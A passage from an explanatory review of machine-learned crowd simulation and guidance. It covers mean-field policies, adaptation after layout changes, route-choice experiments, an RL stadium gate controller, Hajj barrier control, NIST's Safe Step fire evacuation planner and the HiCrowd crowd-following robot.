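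Newer work extends the idea. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) trains a policy to copy an expert. A policy given the crowd's distribution did better than one without it under all the conditions tested. Without the distribution, the policy learned only the expert's average action, much like the crowd that always sends 31 people into corridor A. *Operator Learning for Families of Finite-State Mean-Field Games* (2026) trains a network that takes the starting distribution and the cost function as inputs and returns the equilibrium. The cost function could in principle account for a narrower corridor, but somebody would have to measure the corridor and enter the change.

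Giving every simulated pedestrian the full distribution would make the crowd unrealistically well informed. The method is better suited to people who follow a phone app with access to crowd data.

### Learning after training ends

The policies described so far in this section stay fixed during use. An agent that keeps learning can respond to changes its developer didn't foresee if it makes enough trips.

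To adapt to a change, an agent first has to reduce the influence of old data. After ten new trips, trips from before the change still make up 60 per cent of a stored travel time at a learning rate of 0.05, but only 0.1 per cent at a rate of 0.5. Faster learning also makes the estimate less reliable. If trip times vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the stored time has a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds at the higher rate and 1.6 seconds at the lower one.

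Neural networks can also lose knowledge that is still useful, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. This is why Vizzari and Cecconello ended with retraining, and why Perrin and colleagues used every starting distribution in each round instead of finishing one before starting the next. Wu and colleagues found that their policy forgot some starting distributions if its store of recent experience was too small. An agent that adapts to a month of building work may therefore need to keep practising with the old layout, or else relearn it when the work ends.

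A change detector lets an agent learn slowly in normal times and quickly after a change. Suppose an agent expects a trip to take 45 seconds. After each trip, it takes the extra time, subtracts an allowance of 5 seconds, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total exceeds 30, the agent discards its old estimate. If trips start taking 60 seconds, the total passes 30 on the fourth slow trip. A single 70-second trip adds only 20, and four normal trips bring the total back to zero. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

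The detector works only on routes that the agent uses, so the agent still has to explore. In the earlier example of the north and south corridors, exploring added an average of 1.1 seconds per trip while the north corridor was still 15 seconds slower.

When everyone adapts at once, continued learning can be worse than a frozen policy. Suppose that each day, three people switch to the faster corridor for every second of difference in travel time. At corridor A's normal width, the crowd's distance from the split that equalizes travel times shrinks by a fifth each day.

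After A narrows, the trip through it takes 20 seconds longer than the trip through B. Under the rule, 60 people should now leave A, but only 50 use it, so all 50 switch to B. The next day, everyone takes B and needs 50 seconds. A would have taken 20, so 90 people go back to it. Those 90 need 92 seconds each, and the average trip takes 86. Then they all leave A again, and the average keeps alternating between 50 and 86 seconds, whereas the frozen policy would have kept it at 50.

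The swings start because each person who switches now changes the difference between the corridors by 1 second instead of 0.6, so a speed of adaptation that was safe before the change is now too fast. Developers can limit how many agents reconsider their route on the same day, but they have to choose the limit before they know how large the change will be.

Agents that keep learning can adapt to change in simulations, as Q-learners did when a new line opened on the simplified Amsterdam metro map. Those agents had thousands of rounds to adapt, while people evacuating a building usually get only one trip.

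## Using learned crowds and guidance for real decisions

A planner who tests a building with a simulated crowd has to choose between an efficient crowd, which shows how fast the building could empty if everyone chose well, and a lifelike one, which shows how fast it probably would empty.

Suppose the rules for the two-corridor example require everyone to be out within 45 seconds. An efficient crowd divides evenly and takes 40 seconds, so the building passes. If 70 of the 100 people take corridor A because it is shorter when empty, they need 48 seconds and the building fails. Agents trained to minimise travel time would therefore represent ordinary visitors poorly. They are more useful for finding a good plan, provided staff can get people to follow it.

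### A crowded gate or a longer walk

In *Route Choice in Pedestrian Simulation*, Crociani, Vizzari and colleagues (2016) measured how people make this choice. They asked 46 students at the University of Tokyo to cross an area of 7.2 by 12 metres with three gates halfway across. The routes through the nearest, middle and farthest gates were 12.1, 12.9 and 14.8 metres long. The students had to reach the other side quickly without pushing. The researchers tried four combinations of open gates in random order, four times each. The table shows averages.

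| Open gates | Used nearest | Used middle | Used farthest | Seconds until the last person left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest only | 46 | – | – | 24.3 |
| Nearest and middle | 23.25 | 22.75 | – | 19.4 |
| Nearest and farthest | 28 | – | 18 | 19.6 |
| All three | 20.75 | 18 | 7.25 | 19.1 |

Half the students used the second gate when it added less than a metre to the walk, and 39 per cent still used it when it added 2.7 metres. Students who took a longer route had usually entered on the side closer to it, after others had already headed for the nearest gate. Some also seemed to follow a person ahead who had chosen the farthest gate.

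All the students were men of about 20, and they got through the gates unusually fast. Crociani and colleagues gave their simulated students a speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which the shortest route takes 7.6 seconds. The 46 students must therefore have passed the single gate in about 17 seconds, or 2.7 per second. The gate was a metre wide, and Schadschneider and colleagues compared maximum flows of only 1.2 to 1.8 people per second per metre. Families with luggage would form a longer queue and might divide differently.

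Festival visitors divided much less evenly. In *Fluctuations in pedestrian dynamics routing choices*, Gabbana, Toschi and colleagues (2022) used overhead sensors to track about 100,000 people at a light festival in Eindhoven. Visitors could walk straight past a large pillar or take a curved path around its other side, which was 6 to 40 per cent longer, depending on how the researchers measured it. When fewer than ten people were in the area, about 95 per cent took the straight path. More people took the detour when the area was busier, but even with 20 people present, all of them were on the straight path about one time in ten. The researchers conclude that people sometimes follow others instead of spreading out.

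The flow past the pillar was about as low as if everyone had gone straight on, up to 20 per cent below what an even split would have allowed. But an even split would not have been quickest for each walker. The researchers measured speed on either path as about 1.012 − 0.017n metres per second, where n is the number of people on that path. If the detour was 35 per cent longer, travel times for 20 people would have been equal with about 17 on the straight path and three on the detour. If it was 6 per cent longer, the equal-time split would have been about 11 and nine. Much of the imbalance may therefore have been sensible. The moments when all 20 people took the same path are better evidence of inefficiency, because anyone who switched would have saved time.

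Gabbana and colleagues could reproduce these patterns only by letting walking speed and the perceived length of the detour vary randomly from person to person. A simulation that always splits the crowd in the average proportions would leave out the times when one path is packed and the other is empty.

### Less efficient agents

After the Tokyo experiment, Crociani and colleagues built a hand-written model in which agents choose routes with some randomness. An agent is more likely to choose a route if it expects a short walk, if few people are heading for the next gate, and if someone nearby has just switched to that route. The experiment had also been compared with a simpler model, where agents avoided others only when choosing their next step. When the nearest and middle gates were open, about 23 students used the middle one, compared with about 15 agents in the simpler model. No agent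 in that model ever used the farthest gate. The new model came close to the real numbers in every arrangement, but the researchers had adjusted its settings to the same data, so the match is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new experiment would be.

In *Neither Dumb nor Optimal*, Crociani, Vizzari and Bandini (2018) simulated 1,000 spectators leaving four stands through a shared hall with 11 exits. In an earlier version of the model, agents had calculated the effect of visible congestion precisely and tried to take the quickest route. The new agents made rough estimates and copied neighbours who changed their plans. The researchers ran each version 50 times and call the new results "more plausible, although farther from optimality". They compared the versions with one another and not with spectators leaving a real stadium, so the claim of plausibility rests on how people had behaved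 in smaller settings.

The researchers also tested closing the middle gateway between the stands and the hall. Leaving the stands became harder, but the hall was much less crowded and the stadium emptied sooner. As in Braess's paradox, removing a route helped everyone. The benefit depends on how badly people crowd the hall when the gateway is open, so a planner who tested the closure with perfectly efficient agents might see little reason to close the gateway.

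### Comparing a learned crowd with people

Before using a learned crowd to choose a design, a planner could test it on an experiment like the one in Tokyo. The developer would adjust the reward and the amount of practice until the agents behaved like the students in two of the four arrangements, then run the agents in the other two without further adjustment. If they also behaved like the students there, that would be much better evidence than matching all four arrangements after tuning.

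Total time is a poor measure for this comparison. It differed by only half a second among the three arrangements with more than one open gate, although the students divided very differently among the gates. Agents could match the time while choosing the wrong gates, which might matter a great deal in a larger building. The planner should therefore compare how many people use each gate, when they choose it and where they are standing at the time.

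The spread between runs matters as well as the average. In the four runs with all gates open, 12, 5, 7 and 5 students used the farthest gate. A simulation that sent seven agents there every time would roughly match the average but never produce the run with 12. Four runs with the same students give only a rough idea of the natural variation, so an exact match would mean little.

Martínez Gil's two-exit experiment shows why simulated and real crowds have to be compared in the same layout. About a fifth of the agents he counted at the exits took the far one, compared with 39 per cent of the students who could choose between the nearest and farthest gates. But the agents' detour was longer and their crowd was smaller, so the difference doesn't show that the agents were unrealistic. Even agents that passed the Tokyo test would still need the tests under changed conditions described earlier. Data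 from 46 students also can't validate a simulation of 5,000 people.

### Closing gates to spread a stadium crowd

A controller that directs people should be as efficient as possible, but the simulated people it trains on need to respond to guidance as real people would. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedestrian Guidance*, Shimizu, Hara and Iwata trained a controller for visitors walking from six stations to the six gates of the National Stadium in Tokyo. Every ten minutes, it can temporarily close some of the gates, and visitors then walk to the nearest open one.

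The aim is to reduce average travel time, but measuring that directly would mean tracking individuals. Shimizu and colleagues instead count how many people are walking at each moment. Little's law connects the two quantities. Someone who walks for 30 seconds appears in the count for 30 seconds and so adds 30 to its total over time. If I people have travel times τ₁ to τ_I, N_t of them are walking at time t, and the controller counts them every Δ seconds, then:

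τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_I ≈ Δ × (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_T)

Dividing both sides by I gives the average travel time. For example, three people set off at 0, 10 and 20 seconds and walk for 20, 30 and 40 seconds. In successive ten-second intervals, the numbers walking are 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. These add up to 9, and multiplying by the interval length of 10 seconds gives 90 seconds, the same as 20 + 30 + 40. Dividing by three people gives an average of 30 seconds, without identifying anyone. The method works only if the count continues until everyone has arrived, so the simulations run for 250 minutes.

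The reward compares the current count with the count at the same moment if all gates had stayed open:

reward = (count with all gates open − current count) ÷ count with all gates open

If 5,000 people would have been walking and only 4,000 are, the reward is 0.2. It can't fall below −1. This reward is not exactly equivalent to minimising average travel time, although Shimizu and colleagues describe it that way. It divides by a count that changes over time, so removing 100 walkers when there would have been 200 gives a reward of 0.5, while removing 100 when there would have been 5,000 gives 0.02, even though both save the same amount of walking time. A reward based on the plain count is exactly equivalent but worked less well in the tests, probably because it was harder to learn from.

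The controller receives the number of people on each of 317 roads at each of the last four time steps. The researchers trained it on crowds of 10,000 to 80,000 people with Advantage Actor-Critic, a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate future rewards. They then tested it in 90 new scenarios with up to 90,000 people. With all gates open, the average trip took about 25 minutes.

| Method | Travel time compared with leaving all gates open (%) |
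|---|---|
| Repeated simulation of each scenario | 74.1 |
| Controller with the reward above | 79.8 |
| Hand-written rule | 87.5 |
| Controller rewarded for a low plain count | 91.9 |
| Controller rewarded for each new arrival | 132.5 |

The hand-written rule closes the gate with the most crowded approach road if any approach has more than one person per square metre. The trained controller did better, but a rule with a different threshold might have come closer. Repeated simulation did better still, but it needed 975 simulations per scenario, which took about 25 minutes, while the controller decides in about five milliseconds. Rewarding the controller for arrivals made trips longer than they were with no guidance. Everyone gets into the stadium eventually, so the total number of arrivals is the same whatever the controller does, and only discounting makes earlier arrivals worth more.

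The controller has worked only in simulation. It depends on one fixed road network and a count from every road, and Shimizu and colleagues don't expect to have all those counts in practice.

They also assume that everyone walks to the nearest open gate as soon as another one closes. In the two-corridor example, a controller designed for full obedience sends 42 people into A and 58 into B, for an average of 39.6 seconds. If half the crowd ignores it and takes A, 71 people end up there and the average rises to 44.7 seconds. A controller trained with such a crowd could send all the obedient people into B and bring the average down to 40 seconds.

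Obedience can also change with experience. Under the planner's split, people in B need 4.8 seconds more than people in A, so regular visitors may learn to ignore the advice. At the stadium, someone who has seen a closed gate reopen after ten minutes may wait in front of it next time. The controller would then have to handle a crowd at a closed gate, which never formed in its training.

### Moving barriers in a pilgrimage crowd

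Alolyan and colleagues trained their barrier controller on crowds of 100 to 700 people. They started from a picture of a real crowd, marked the walkable areas, obstacles and barriers by hand, and used a program to locate people's heads. They then built the scene in JuPedSim, an open-source pedestrian simulator, and placed each person where the program had found them. No one knows the ideal barrier layout for such a scene, so the controller had to find a good one by trial and error.

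The controller learned with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that favours varied actions as well as high rewards, so it keeps exploring. Its reward is a penalty equal to a weighted sum of the share of people who have stopped and the loss of speed compared with the desired maximum. The table gives averages across crowd sizes.

| Barriers | People stopped (%) | Speed (1 = desired maximum) | People passing per second |
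|---|---|---|---|
| Existing layout | 10.4 | 0.887 | 4.60 |
| Controlled | 7.2 | 0.942 | 5.10 |
| All open | 3.5 | 1.000 | 5.45 |
| All closed | 64.2 | 0.304 | 1.99 |

The controlled barriers improved on the existing layout, but the crowd moved best with all barriers open. Alolyan and colleagues reject that option because the barriers are there to regulate the flow. However, the reward includes only stopping and speed, and both are better with every barrier open. Regulation therefore has to come from limits on how the controller can move the barriers rather than from the reward.

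A higher flow may not be desirable. The controller lets through about 30 more people a minute than the existing layout. If the barriers protect a narrow place further on, the extra people could cause a jam outside the simulated scene, where it wouldn't affect the reward.

The researchers presented an earlier version at a forum on Hajj research in 2026, but they have not tried the controller with a real crowd. Before they do, they want to calibrate distances in the scene against known widths and test the controller with live observations. Each simulated person has a destination assigned from the original scene, but real pilgrims may head for a gap when they see it opening, or stop because a moving barrier separates them from their group. Either response would change the flows that the controller learned to manage.

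### Exit signs that change during a fire

Safe Step, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chooses escape routes for people in a burning building. The program could control electronic exit signs that point people away from a door before the fire makes it unsafe, according to NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step*.

Safe Step measures danger by *fractional effective dose*, which adds up a person's exposure to toxic gases over time. For example, one exit might be 20 seconds away, on a route where the smoke will have thickened by the time the person is halfway. The first ten seconds add 0.001 per second and the last ten add 0.02 per second, for a total of 0.21. Another exit might be 40 seconds away through thin smoke that adds 0.001 per second, for a total of 0.04. Safe Step would choose the farther exit, while a planner that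 uses only the current smoke levels would choose the nearer one.

*Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes Safe Step, a path planner trained using a deep Q-network and a reward based on the dose an evacuee would receive. Data on how conditions change as a fire spreads came from a NIST fire simulator. In one test, the dose on Safe Step's route was about 62 per cent lower than on the route chosen by Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight. In another, Safe Step found a usable route where the planner based on Dijkstra's algorithm failed. It also found low-dose routes from arbitrary starting points in a more complex building.

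According to NIST, the conventional planners rely on current conditions. Safe Step learned from simulated fires how conditions develop, so some of its advantage probably comes from anticipating the fire. Comparing it with a conventional planner that has the same forecast would test more strictly what reinforcement learning adds.

The current version works on a single storey and does not model crowding among evacuees. Suppose 200 people in the example above follow the sign to the far exit and arrive together, and the exit door lets one person through each second. The last person waits more than three minutes in thin smoke and receives a dose of about 0.24, more than a lone person would get on the way to the near exit. NIST plans a multi-agent version that could divide people among exits and keep access clear for firefighters.

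In use, Safe Step would rely on live readings from sensors in the building and would not have to run a fire simulation. NIST estimates that such technology could start to appear in five to ten years, subject to reliability tests and regulatory approval. People's reactions could make Safe Step's timing wrong long before crowding did. Someone who hesitates at a sign pointing away from the familiar exit, or turns back to find a colleague, will reach the rest of the route later than the program assumed, when the smoke may be thicker.

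### A robot that walks with the crowd

Robots have made more progress in real crowds. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to prevent a common failure in which a robot can't find a safe way to move and stops among pedestrians. Their robot looks for people going its way and moves with them.

In HiCrowd, a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic picks a *follow point*, a place near the robot to aim for. A second program plans ten short steps towards this point while keeping away from people, carries out the first step and plans again. The policy picks a new follow point only after the robot has taken ten steps, so the robot may respond late when the crowd changes suddenly.

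The robot's reward includes terms for reaching the goal, getting closer to it, and matching a nearby group's speed, direction and position. The matching term is the product of three scores. A robot one metre from the nearest member of a group, moving at the group's speed and in its direction, earns 0.37 for this term. If its direction differs by 15 degrees, it earns 0.14. Only the best-matching group counts, so the robot can leave one group for another.

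Zhu and colleagues tested HiCrowd in scenes from recordings of real pedestrians and in artificial scenes with two opposing streams. Pedestrians reacted to the robot in half the tests and kept to fixed paths in the rest. The table compares HiCrowd with its short-range planner heading straight for the goal.

| Scene | HiCrowd: success (collisions), % | Planner alone: success (collisions), % |
|---|---|---|
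| Recorded scenes, people react | 100 (0) | 98 (0) |
| Recorded scenes, people don't react | 88 (12) | 76 (9) |
| Opposing streams, people react | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Opposing streams, people don't react | 99 (1) | 91 (9) |

In the recorded scenes with people who didn't react, HiCrowd collided slightly more often than the planner alone. But it succeeded more often because it never ran out of time, whereas the planner did in 15 per cent of runs. As in the tests by Yao and colleagues, results were best when pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot.

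The researchers then ran the robot 20 times in a crowded science museum, without retraining. It often had to get around about ten people, and they saw no collisions or freezing. Twenty trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent per trial. Computing a follow point took about 0.005 seconds, and planning a movement took about 0.15 seconds. The researchers don't report museum trials of another method for comparison, or how much the robot slowed visitors down. A supervisor had to hold a handle for the robot to move, and visitors may have been making way for that person. Zhu and colleagues also used the robot at Expo 2025 in Osaka but give no figures from there.

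HiCrowd relies on the movement it can currently see. Other robots use maps that record the directions and speeds at which people usually move in each place. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier planner calculated such patterns in advance, so it has difficulty adapting to changes as they happen. These maps have the same weakness as a learned congestion cost. If a museum reverses its one-way route, the map will direct the robot into the oncoming crowd until someone updates the map.

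Live observation has a much shorter range. HiCrowd detects people up to 5 metres away. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second and a stream of people walks towards it at 0.9 metres per second, it has about 2.6 seconds before they meet. With a map, the robot could anticipate the stream much earlier. It could use the map to choose a side of the hall, then switch to what it sees once people come within range, giving the map less weight whenever it doesn't match what the robot sees.

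The robot can also change the flow it is trying to follow. Visitors may stop to look at it, and a robot that has learned to match the group ahead will then slow down with them. If several robots use the same policy, they may follow one another. Zhu and colleagues tested one robot at a time, so neither their simulations nor the museum trials show how a crowd would move if such robots were common.
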